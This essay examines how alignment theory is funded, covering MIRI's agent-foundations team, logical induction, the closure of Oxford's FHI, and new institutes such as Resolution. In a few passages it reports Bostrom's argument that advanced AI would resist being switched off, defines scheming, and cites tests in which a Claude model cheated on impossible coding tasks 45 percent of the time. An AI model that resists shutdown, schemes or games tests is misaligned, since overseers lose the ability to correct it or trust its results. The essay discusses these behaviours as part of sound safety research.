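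Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares set up the team, backed it within MIRI and gave it a direction. In 2014 Soares and Benja Fallenstein published a research agenda that listed the problems MIRI wanted to solve, such as how an agent should make decisions and how it could trust a smarter successor. Researchers could choose a problem and how to attack it. They had less freedom than a professor at the Institute, and the arrangement was closer to a special year with no end date.

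### What logical induction is

One problem on the list was how to reason under logical uncertainty, which means being unsure of something that already follows from what you know. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed a solution in the paper *Logical Induction*.

Suppose someone asks whether a certain digit of π, far beyond any that a computer has reached, is a 7. A sensible person would say the chance is 10 percent. But the digit follows from the definition of π, and in standard probability theory a reasoner must already know everything that follows from their beliefs, so the only permitted answers are 0 and 100 percent. An AI system has the same difficulty when it tries to predict what another program, or a modified version of itself, will do. The answer follows from the code but may take too long to work out.

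Garrabrant and his co-authors imagined a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the market's probability for the claim. Each day a slow but reliable process announces more theorems. The traders are all the computer programs that can decide reasonably quickly what to buy and sell. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can exploit the market.

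This condition alone makes the prices sensible in many ways. If a claim costs 50 cents and its negation costs 30, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar. If such mispricing continued, traders could make unlimited profits, so the two prices must eventually add up to a dollar.

A similar argument applies to the digits of π. Suppose the market keeps charging 20 cents for a share in the claim that a distant digit is 7. A trader who sells one share on each of 1,000 such digits takes in $200. If the digits are as evenly spread as they seem to be, the trader later pays out about $100 and keeps the other $100. Traders could repeat this forever, so the price has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

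The harder part was to prove that a computer can find such prices. Each day the algorithm combines more of the traders into one big trader, and gives each of them a limited budget so that one trader's losses can't hide another's gains. It then looks for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that these prices exist, as long as traders change their orders gradually when prices change. The algorithm allows a gain of at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on:

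**1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1**

The big trader can therefore never win more than a dollar in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the big trader's winnings would grow without limit too, so no trader can exploit it.

A logical inductor also learns to believe theorems that fit a pattern long before they are proved, and it comes to trust its own future beliefs. But these guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't show how accurate the prices are on a given day. The algorithm is also far too slow to be useful.

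"Logical Induction" answers a question that had troubled philosophers and computer scientists, and researchers without deadlines found the answer within about two years of the agenda. The result did not make any AI system safer. The leading systems are neural networks that their developers do not build as logical inductors. The proof shows that the definition of a logical inductor can be met, but not that it describes real AI systems.

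### MIRI gives up on its own research

In 2017 MIRI announced that it was exploring new directions (MIRI 2017) and started a second line of alignment research that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed." MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, and kept the agent-foundations team going without trying to expand it.

MIRI did not find a research plan it believed in. In the strategy update, Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI would now try to persuade governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) called public communication and policy change the "new top priority." By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research, including its own, had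 gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster."

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a note to the strategy update. She thought MIRI was best at research and wanted it to do more, including experiments. She suggested that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

In its newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent-foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it run as a separate group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that a full separation made more sense. A supporter who was helping the team organize came to think it might be better off with an employer that believed in its work. But that summer the members had not agreed on a leader or a joint plan.

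One of them, Abram Demski, described the change in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year discussing the team's future, and then applying for grants and jobs. He had been out of work for over a month. He planned to continue his research on when an intelligent system can trust another one, or a changed version of itself. To fund it, he opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters make monthly payments. Two hundred people giving $50 a month would provide a salary of $120,000.

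*Logical Induction* had five authors, and only Soares is still at MIRI. He is now its president and has mostly turned to warning the public about AI. MIRI (2025) described a communications team and a governance team. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies.

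### Grants and freedom at FHI

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project with money from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and Oxford's largest donor. Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first researchers, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), when it closed. He says that FHI tried to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures, but warns that his account is not unbiased.

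The journalist Tom Ough gives a similar account in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. He writes that nobody had to teach and that the pressure to publish in the usual places eased over time. Bostrom compared his staff to jewels and wanted to give them a setting with as few distractions as possible. They held very few planning meetings and adopted Hamming's questions about which problems matter and why people aren't working on them.

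Much of the conversation happened at whiteboards. Sandberg recalls in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that a test calculation on a public whiteboard often drew other people in. Some of these discussions grew into long collaborations, and at the very least he got quick criticism.

FHI had much less freedom in its early years. Its first major project was a study of the ethics of human enhancement, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008. The staff tried to produce the promised deliverables while protecting time for the questions that interested them. Besides Bostrom, FHI had only three salaried researchers. They sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and felt that their papers had to make sense to other academics.

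They still published a great deal. FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. If the four of them wrote all the journal papers, that is nearly six each per year. Sandberg admits that some of this research was done to satisfy grants, but some of it became widely cited. The demands did make them spend part of their time on other people's questions, which a count of papers can't show.

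Grants continued to steer some of FHI's work. The reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study whether insurers were creating a shared risk by all using the same catastrophe models. This was about a fifth of FHI's funding up to 2016. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural fit, though Ough reports that he found it fascinating.

### A chapter that became a book

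In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. He planned one chapter on AI, but the subject was deeper than he had expected, and the chapter kept growing until he made AI the subject of the whole book.

A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote papers of its own. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers over the next two years. *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. In it, Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

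This is the best evidence from FHI for letting researchers choose their topics. A funder who had paid for a book on existential risks, due in 2012, could reasonably have told Bostrom to shorten the chapter. Most of FHI's money instead came on broad terms from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had endowed. FHI's second large grant was for studying long-range technological change, which covered almost anything Bostrom might want to write about AI.

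But Bostrom had been writing about the risks of machine intelligence since before FHI existed, and he might have written the book in an ordinary university post. His FHI colleague Toby Ord later wrote a popular book on existential risks, *The Precipice* (2020).

### The quarrel with Oxford

FHI was no longer short of money after *Superintelligence*. In 2018, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave it £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI grew to about 40 staff and started a two-year program for young researchers.

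The faculty had to approve FHI's hiring and handle its money, and the two had different ideas about how to do this. FHI's staff invented a unit of work called "the Oxford," equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The faculty and FHI also disagreed about what good work was. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

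In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy." He also accepts some of the blame, since FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other departments would take its messages, and kept its informal structure too long as it grew.

Other former staff were more critical of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the program for young researchers, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on large questions about the future, outlasted FHI under the same faculty, so Oxford's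 bureaucracy alone was not enough to close an institute of this kind.

FHI's short contracts made the hiring freeze much more damaging. Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI had used contracts of two or three years to take chances on unusual people. It offered an extension to about 30 percent of them. At that rate, a staff of 40 would shrink to 12 in about three years without new hires. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level.

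In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email from 1996 in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence. The university suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist, and he returned to work. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of administrative capacity and had denied that the email played any part. Publicly, the university said only that it regularly reviewed how it organized research.

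In the "Learnings" section of his history, Sandberg concludes that funders help most by giving long-term money with few restrictions on topic, and that this matters more than the amount. But he also recommends short renewable contracts for researchers, so he wants the organization to have the security that Flexner gave to individual professors. Short contracts let FHI correct its hiring mistakes, which the Institute cannot do. They would also deter an established academic who had to give up a tenured post, and Sandberg concedes that they were not good for people's careers.

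Many of the staff have continued the work elsewhere. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had already left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organization. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Jan Leike as head of an alignment team at Anthropic and Allan Dafoe, who founded the governance team, at Google DeepMind. After leaving FHI, Leike helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people prefer. Companies now use versions of this method in all the major chatbots. Ord stayed in Oxford to work on AI governance, and Sandberg joined a new center for studying the future in Stockholm.

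In 2005 few academics took seriously the idea that AI might cause human extinction, but it has since spread well beyond these two institutes. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing this risk should be a global priority. Bostrom and Yudkowsky helped spread the idea, but so did rapid progress in AI.

### Why they ended

The two endings had different causes:

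| Possible cause | MIRI's agent-foundations team | FHI |
|---|---|---|
| The problem was too hard | Probably important | No sign of it |
| Too little feedback | Possibly important | May have hurt the work, but did not close it |
| Lack of money | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Bad relations with a host | Not in the usual sense | The main cause |
| New beliefs about when advanced AI would come | Important | No sign of it |

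MIRI could easily have afforded to keep the small team for a few more years. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and expected to end 2024 with $16 million, or just over two years of reserves. It could not have funded many lifetime posts, because at the Institute's draw rate of 4.84 percent, $16 million yields about $770,000 a year, enough for perhaps three researchers at $250,000 each. Donors have given generously since, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its reserves have roughly tripled. FHI never managed to spend a large part of its £13.3 million.

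MIRI's own explanation involved both difficulty and time, as its leaders had become pessimistic about agent foundations "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes." In late 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll about when AI would match people across a wide range of tasks, and the median answer was nine years. In the earlier example based on Manso's theory, which used five-year periods, someone with thirty years left to work should try a new idea if its chance of success is above one in 13. With ten years left, the chance has to be above one in five. A shorter deadline can therefore make a research program no longer worth pursuing, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it.

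MIRI's leaders evidently doubted agent foundations itself, as well as whether there was enough time for it. After the announcement, a reader pointed out that MIRI was campaigning for a long halt to AI development, and asked why it wouldn't fund the people who could use the extra years. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he thought it was good that the research existed.

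The team may still have done good work. The employee who answered donors' questions thought that it had been a clear success and that its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI, but that the later research push had produced essentially nothing. MIRI's leaders judged the team by a much higher standard, whether it would solve alignment in time. Eleven years is also a short trial for this kind of theory, given how long some results take to prove useful.

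Lack of feedback may have slowed MIRI down. For years it kept new research secret by default, because it feared others might use the results to build dangerous AI sooner. Demski thought the secrecy cut researchers off from useful criticism and slowed them significantly, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. Secrecy can't have been the only problem, since MIRI published *Logical Induction* and still had no way to test it on the systems companies were building.

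Critics also say that MIRI formed its main ideas before modern neural networks existed and has not revised them enough. The employee answered that the argument never depended on how anyone would build the AI, only on how powerful it was and how hard it would be to give it the right goals. If that is right, theorists lose less by working far from real systems. But the claim would also make it hard to prove them wrong with evidence from real systems.

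FHI had more outside contact, with visitors from many fields and regular appearances at AI conferences. Even so, Sandberg thinks its members came to share a view of the future that needed to be challenged more. Bostrom kept a running score of FHI's progress on a whiteboard, and told Ough that its workings were "shrouded in mystery." None of this seems to have influenced the faculty, which objected to how FHI behaved as a neighbor.

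MIRI and FHI show that theorists can do original work on AI risk without teaching duties or deadlines, but not how often this happens. People remember the two institutes partly because they became influential, and nobody has tracked a similar group of theorists who had to teach. Neither case shows how a lifetime post would affect such work.

MIRI and the Oxford institute show what can happen to researchers without permanent posts. A team at MIRI lost its jobs when the leaders changed their minds about its work, and a hiring freeze at Oxford slowly emptied an institute that had millions in the bank. By contrast, when most of the Institute for Advanced Study's professors declared no confidence in their director in 1973, all of them kept their jobs. Permanent posts would have protected the researchers at MIRI and Oxford, but they would also have obliged MIRI to keep funding work its leaders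 no longer believed in, when they thought the money could do more good elsewhere.

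## Would a permanent institute suit alignment theory

Nobody seems to have offered alignment theorists lifetime posts, which could have kept MIRI's team together. Funders mostly offer them grants for particular projects, a few months with a mentor, or jobs on a large team with a director. A donor endowing an institute would have to expect it to do better than these arrangements.

### Grants and short fellowships

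The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The fund awarded £27 million to 60 projects, about one in 13 applications, for an average of £450,000 each.

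Reviewers scored every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101, and UK AISI's staff helped those applicants refine their plans and budgets. Some of the winners are doing quite basic theory, even though this process seems likely to reject anyone who could not say what they expected to find. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's numbers during training. Today's optimisers find good networks, but nobody can predict which one. Silverstein helped develop an optimiser whose results should follow a known probability distribution, and the grant pays to test it at a larger scale. Two well-known economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems.

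People like these already have secure jobs, so a project grant gives them much of what a year in Princeton or Berlin would. It helps a theorist without a job much less, because they may never get another. When UK AISI announced the winners, it said another round would open that summer. According to its *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though other academic grants should follow.

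Iliad, an organization for applied mathematics in AI alignment, works with people who are newer to the subject. It runs a taught course of three or four weeks and a three-month mentored research fellowship, and chooses people by their estimated mathematical strength. According to Iliad's *Announcing*, the post that introduced both programmes, the course covers agent foundations among other subjects, and people who do well in it can go on to the fellowship.

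A three-month fellowship is a quick way to find out whether a mathematician is any good at alignment, and the Institute's first professors had no such trial period. But three months is too short for much else. Logical induction took about two years. MATS, which runs a similar fellowship, looks for theorists willing to work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work," but it also expects papers or other concrete results by the end, so a sensible fellow would pick a problem that somebody else had already formalized.

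### Resolution

The largest effort in alignment theory is Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at UK AISI, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics. Most of the first staff came from UK AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

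Resolution expects to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It wants better reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. The founders don't know of any single approach likely to provide this, so they plan to pursue several at once and hope that one succeeds. Their list of possible areas includes agent foundations, as part of game theory.

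A few research directors, reporting to Irving, will each run an area, with wide freedom over its direction, its culture and whom to hire. This arrangement gives a director some of the freedom of an Institute professor, but everyone below a director works on a programme that somebody else chose. The arrangement also avoids the trouble Flexner had with his economics School.

The founders' main reason for putting everyone in one organization is speed. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is three years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will have six exchanges before then, while people who talk every week will have about 150.

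They also think that partial results in different fields could fill each other's gaps. One of their examples is debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a weaker judge. Under some assumptions, a theorist can prove that arguing honestly is the best strategy for both. But the proof is useless if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy, and a specialist in how networks learn would be better placed to find out whether it does.

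The univalent foundations group made much the same case for living together in Princeton, though with less urgency. Not all of Resolution's researchers will be in one place, since some work from London and Melbourne.

Money has not been a problem so far. Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which funded FHI under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. $108 million of the grant is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the researchers need.

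### Newer institutes

Two institutes that started in 2026 look more like the one in Princeton. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to start it. RESI plans to have working groups whose leaders decide how to run them, and to regularly host visitors from universities and AI companies.

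The scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), in the San Francisco Bay Area, is Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist. He told reporters in July that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. MAISI launched in September. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute wants "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for measuring the risks. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that its first research semester begins in January 2027, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures, and that it will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would take too long.

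Neither institute seems to offer lifetime posts. Nor does Forethought, a group that compares its style to FHI's and wants its researchers to develop their own agendas. Like most earlier imitators of the Institute for Advanced Study, the new founders have copied its visiting positions but not its permanent professorships.

### What $160 million would buy

Suppose a donor put $160 million into an endowment instead. At a draw rate of 4.5 percent, it would provide $7.2 million a year. If a permanent post cost $300,000 a year, including benefits and modest overhead, that would pay for 24 posts, about as many as the Institute has now.

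The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Sum endowed | Yearly cost per post | Permanent posts |
|---|---|---|
| $160 million | $300,000 | 24 |
| $108 million, the certain part of Resolution's grant | $300,000 | 16 |
| $160 million | $600,000, with computing and support staff | 12 |
| $160 million | $3.7 million, all that the Institute spends per professor | 2 |

The donor could also spend the principal instead of only the income. At $300,000 a year, $160 million pays for about 533 years of one researcher's work. An endowment with a 4.5% annual draw would take about 22 years (1 ÷ 0.045) to pay for the same amount. This break-even point depends only on the draw rate, so the cost per researcher doesn't affect it.

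| Time until the answer is needed | Researcher-years from 24 permanent posts | Researcher-years from spending everything by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 72 | 533 |
| 10 years | 240 | 533 |
| 22 years | 528 | 533 |
| 40 years | 960 | 533 |

The top right figure is unrealistic because it would require hiring 178 good theorists at once. Resolution's plan is more modest. Its grant, spent over four years, would provide $40 million a year, or about $667,000 per person for 60 people. More than half of that could go on computing and other costs.

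The comparison also slightly undervalues the endowment, because the $160 million would still be there at the end. Trustees who saw a deadline coming could start spending the capital, if the donor had allowed it. But they would then have to recruit in a hurry, while everyone else was trying to hire the same people.

Whether to endow a permanent institute or spend the money sooner depends mostly on how much time the donor thinks is left to solve alignment. A donor who expects to need the answer within about twenty years gets more research by spending the money.

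### Who could judge the candidates

Mathematics suited the Institute because leading mathematicians largely agreed on who was good. Alignment researchers agree on much less, as the split at MIRI showed. Arb Research's review of the field for 2025 lists standing critiques of many approaches. These include the mainstream approach of training existing models to behave better, which Arb thinks more than 500 people work on.

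Experts can still agree on whether a proof is correct, and usually on whether its author is a strong mathematician, which is what Iliad tries to measure. They can't so easily tell whether the theorem helps with alignment. Felix Frankfurter objected for the same reason to letting von Neumann judge economists by their mathematics.

An alignment institute could therefore probably fill 24 posts with very good mathematicians. It would have much more trouble judging whether they were working on the right things, and it would be committed to them for thirty years. Letting the first appointees choose the rest would not help, because they would probably choose people who shared their view of the problem.

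### What would correct a mistaken theory

The Institute's mathematicians could rely on proof to catch their errors, though this sometimes took years. Alignment theorists can also use proofs, and Resolution's founders think this gives theory an advantage, writing that a proof is "worth a thousand experiments." But they admit that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof would leave some doubt, which an experiment could reduce.

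Irving told Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, about the kind of surprise that worries him. Around 2022, his team at DeepMind trained a model to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, then trained it on poetry too. It still answered questions politely, but it would also write racist poems. The team noticed the problem because they could ask for a poem and read it, and nobody was harmed.

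Irving expects a sharp change when AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the present data come from before that change. This is a problem for every alignment researcher, but a bigger one for an institute with lifetime posts. A theorist with a permanent post and no regular contact with models might work from a mistaken definition for the rest of their career, whereas a company's researchers at least find out when their method fails on the next model.

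### Whether enough people have proved themselves

When Flexner started looking, he could choose among dozens of mathematicians with international reputations. Agent foundations is tiny by comparison. The Shallow Review website, which presents Arb Research's findings, lists ten papers under that heading and four more on "tiling agents," the question of how a system could change itself and remain safe. Even if every paper had three authors and none wrote more than one, that would be about 40 people, many of them early in their careers.

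The supply of candidates looks better if an institute will take people from neighboring fields. A Fields medallist and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, both started alignment institutes in 2026, and mathematicians, economists and physicists applied to the Alignment Project. But these people have proved themselves in other fields, and Hill and colleagues' findings suggest that a big change of field is risky. An institute should see a mathematician do some good alignment research before it offers them a post for life.

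Competition for such people is intense. Resolution's founders say that experienced researchers are already scarce and that Resolution may make the shortage worse. It pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually do, though less than AI companies once shares are included. Job security may not attract these researchers much. Murfet gave up tenure to work on alignment sooner and with more help. But he is only one person, and people who value security would be less likely to join a start-up.

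### How long the field can wait

The Institute could appoint Gödel and wait because nobody needed the continuum hypothesis settled by 1940. Many people working on alignment think they have a deadline. In June 2026 Irving told Reed that superintelligence could arrive in two to three years, though he said it might take 10 to 20. Even 20 years is less than the 22 an endowment needs to catch up.

Irving has an obvious reason to believe in short deadlines, since he left a government job to start an organization built for speed. But many others in the field, including MIRI's leaders, share his view. RESI's founders ask on their website whether their own approach is fast enough. Their answer begins "It has to be," which is honest but gives no reason for confidence.

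They add that theory can be useful before it is complete. For example, a proof that some kind of safety guarantee is impossible could stop a company from relying on it next year. Irving similarly says that negative results could persuade a company to drop a method or a government to slow things down. This is the best answer to the problem of time, but it applies to theorists in general and doesn't show that they need posts lasting thirty years.

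The case for a permanent institute is stronger if the forecasts are wrong, as forecasts of AI have often been. Researchers who joined the field in 2000 expecting a short race have now worked in it for a quarter of a century, mostly on contracts and grants, and an endowment would have suited them well.

### When a model can prove the theorem

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, and mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years. The proof was written in Lean, so a computer could check every step, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

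This changes what an alignment institute would pay people to do. Theorists have always spent much of their time trying to prove things, and a model may soon do that better and more cheaply than any professor. But Alpöge and Claude did not have to choose their question, because Bernhard Riemann had written it down in 1859. Most questions in alignment are not yet precise enough for anyone to prove anything about them.

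Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. Cryptography, which RESI's founders take as their model, shows why. For centuries people made codes, others broke them, and nobody could say exactly what a secure code was. In 1982 Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition. In one common version, an attacker picks two messages, someone encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to guess which. The code is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do much better than a coin toss:

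**chance of guessing correctly ≤ 1/2 + a negligible amount**

"Negligible" has an exact meaning too. As the key length *n* grows, the extra amount must eventually shrink faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and every other fixed power of 1/*n*.

The definition requires public-key encryption to use randomness, so that the same message looks different each time. Anyone can encrypt a message in a public-key system, so if the same message always came out the same way, the attacker could encrypt both messages and see which result matched. Once cryptographers had the definition, they could prove things about whole families of codes, including security against attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

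Nobody has a definition like this for a dangerous AI system. Researchers say that a system is scheming if it secretly and strategically pursues a goal, but there is no agreed test for whether a system made of numbers has a goal. Agent foundations studies this problem. If AI models can supply the proofs, a few people who are good at choosing definitions could do much more than MIRI's team did in its eleven years.

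Resolution's founders think machines will eventually learn this kind of judgment too, though for now the best human researchers have more of it. An institute that made lifetime appointments in 2026 because such judgment was scarce could find that it was no longer scarce by 2036.

The new abilities have already made mathematicians reconsider what they reward. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians who met that October conclude that the relative merits of different kinds of work are changing fast, and that universities' incentives have to change too. They also want universities and funders to give priority to students and young researchers. The same month, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced $15 million to help mathematicians adapt to the change.

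### Errors that nobody catches

Irving also co-wrote a warning about this approach, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on how to align the next, more capable agents. It argues that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, they could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

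Research tasks can be crisp, meaning that experts agree on what counts as success, or fuzzy, meaning that they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what it implies about a real AI system, or which lines of research deserve more money, is fuzzy. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is consistently wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether.

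Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain are the ones people are worst at noticing. Models also make mistakes that no person would, and they can produce far more research than anyone has time to review. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, a model from early 2026, tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 percent of the time.

They also worry about adding up evidence. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a new system is as likely to be scheming as not, and then reads ten papers, each of which halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming fall to 1 in 2¹⁰, which is about 0.1 percent. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models think. If there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless in that case, the sum is roughly

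**0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05**

The real chance of scheming is 5 percent, about fifty times what the reader thought. This can happen even if none of the ten papers contains an error.

In most sciences people would eventually notice such a mistake and fix it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that with a superintelligent system, people might notice only after releasing the system. Their paper can't show how common the errors would be, because it is an argument and its few measurements come from models that have since been surpassed. The argument is still good, and Lean does not remove the difficulty, because it checks that a theorem follows from its definitions but cannot check whether those definitions are the right ones.

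If nobody can fully trust a large volume of research from similar models, it helps to have theorists at a permanent institute who have time to read slowly and no product to release. If they work from different assumptions, they are also less likely to make the same mistakes as everyone else. But human reviewers share biases too, and a small group that has worked together for twenty years may share more than most, so three small institutes that disagreed would protect against shared mistakes better than one large one.

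### The case for lifetime posts

Independence is a better reason for lifetime posts than productivity. AI companies pay for much of the research that might embarrass them. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes a fair case for work outside such companies, arguing that outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It also says that OpenAI's money does not influence the choice of projects, and there is no sign that it has. But researchers who hope for a second grant may still censor themselves.

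Philanthropy may not be much more independent. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Stan points out that the money for scrutinizing AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value them. It would run out if the companies did badly, and the donors would have grown rich from the companies' success.

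An endowment solves this if the trustees control it and don't keep it in AI shares. The Institute might not exist if the Bambergers had still owned their store when the market crashed. Once the money is safely invested, no donor can withdraw it over an unwelcome paper.

Resolution's founders care about independence for a related reason, because they may find only obstacles and it is easier to say so loudly from outside a company. A permanent post would help even more. Someone whose job depends on a research programme has a reason not to prove that it can't work, but a professor with a lifetime post can publish the proof and start on something else.

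The other good reason for a permanent institute is that it would give theorists room to pursue unfashionable ideas. The founders of Resolution think that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that a theorist who joins a company gets drawn into urgent work on the next model. Arb Research's figures put safety staff at less than 5 percent of the workforce at each of the five big companies it compared, which suggests that few people are available to explore other approaches anyway.

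In 2004, when most computer scientists had lost interest in neural networks, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research started a small programme on them under Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio joined him, and the three later shared a Turing Award for work that today's AI systems depend on. The programme is a good example of how long-term funding can help an unfashionable field. But the Canadian institute mainly paid for the group to meet and work together, and all three had ordinary university jobs with students.

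### The case against

The best argument against a permanent institute is that it would spend most of its money after the problem had been settled, for better or worse. If Irving's shorter estimate is right, the whole $160 million would still be unspent when superintelligence arrived.

A small endowed institute might also struggle to get access to the best models. Resolution's founders expect companies to withhold some of their most capable systems from the public for long periods, and to share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. Such security is expensive, but a large organization can spread the cost over many projects. An institute living on $7.2 million a year would have to choose between security, computing and people. If models now do much of the work of proving theorems, a theorist without a large computing budget is at a disadvantage.

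A permanent institute also risks appointing the wrong people, and that risk is much higher in a young field. The Institute's mathematicians took up posts in a subject that was more than two thousand years old, and its standards for what counted as a theorem were unlikely to change. An alignment institute founded in 2013 might have filled every post with people whose ideas took shape before anyone had seen a large language model. Some would have adapted, but because their posts were permanent, nobody could have required them to.

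A bigger team does not fix bad judgment. Resolution could spend all its money on the wrong definitions within a few years, and its single funder could decline to renew, but that failure would at least end.

### Designs in between

A donor could also fund posts that last longer than a three-month fellowship but less than a lifetime, and five-year posts seem the most promising. The Hughes investigators did well on terms of about this length. If Irving's shorter estimate is right, a five-year post would also outlast the problem, so it would give a theorist nearly all the freedom of a permanent one.

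Review would be the difficult part, because if experts disagree about which research matters, a panel may reward people who agree with it. The panel could do better by asking narrower questions, such as whether the researcher has made claims that could turn out to be wrong, whether anyone outside the institute has tried to use the work, and whether the researcher dropped an idea when it failed and said so publicly. A good record on these questions would count for more than a list of papers, especially now that AI models can write papers in bulk.

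The institute could keep a few permanent posts as a reward for people who had done well for five or ten years. Manso's theory favors such late rewards. By then the institute would know the candidates far better than Flexner knew his, and it would also know more about how much time was left.

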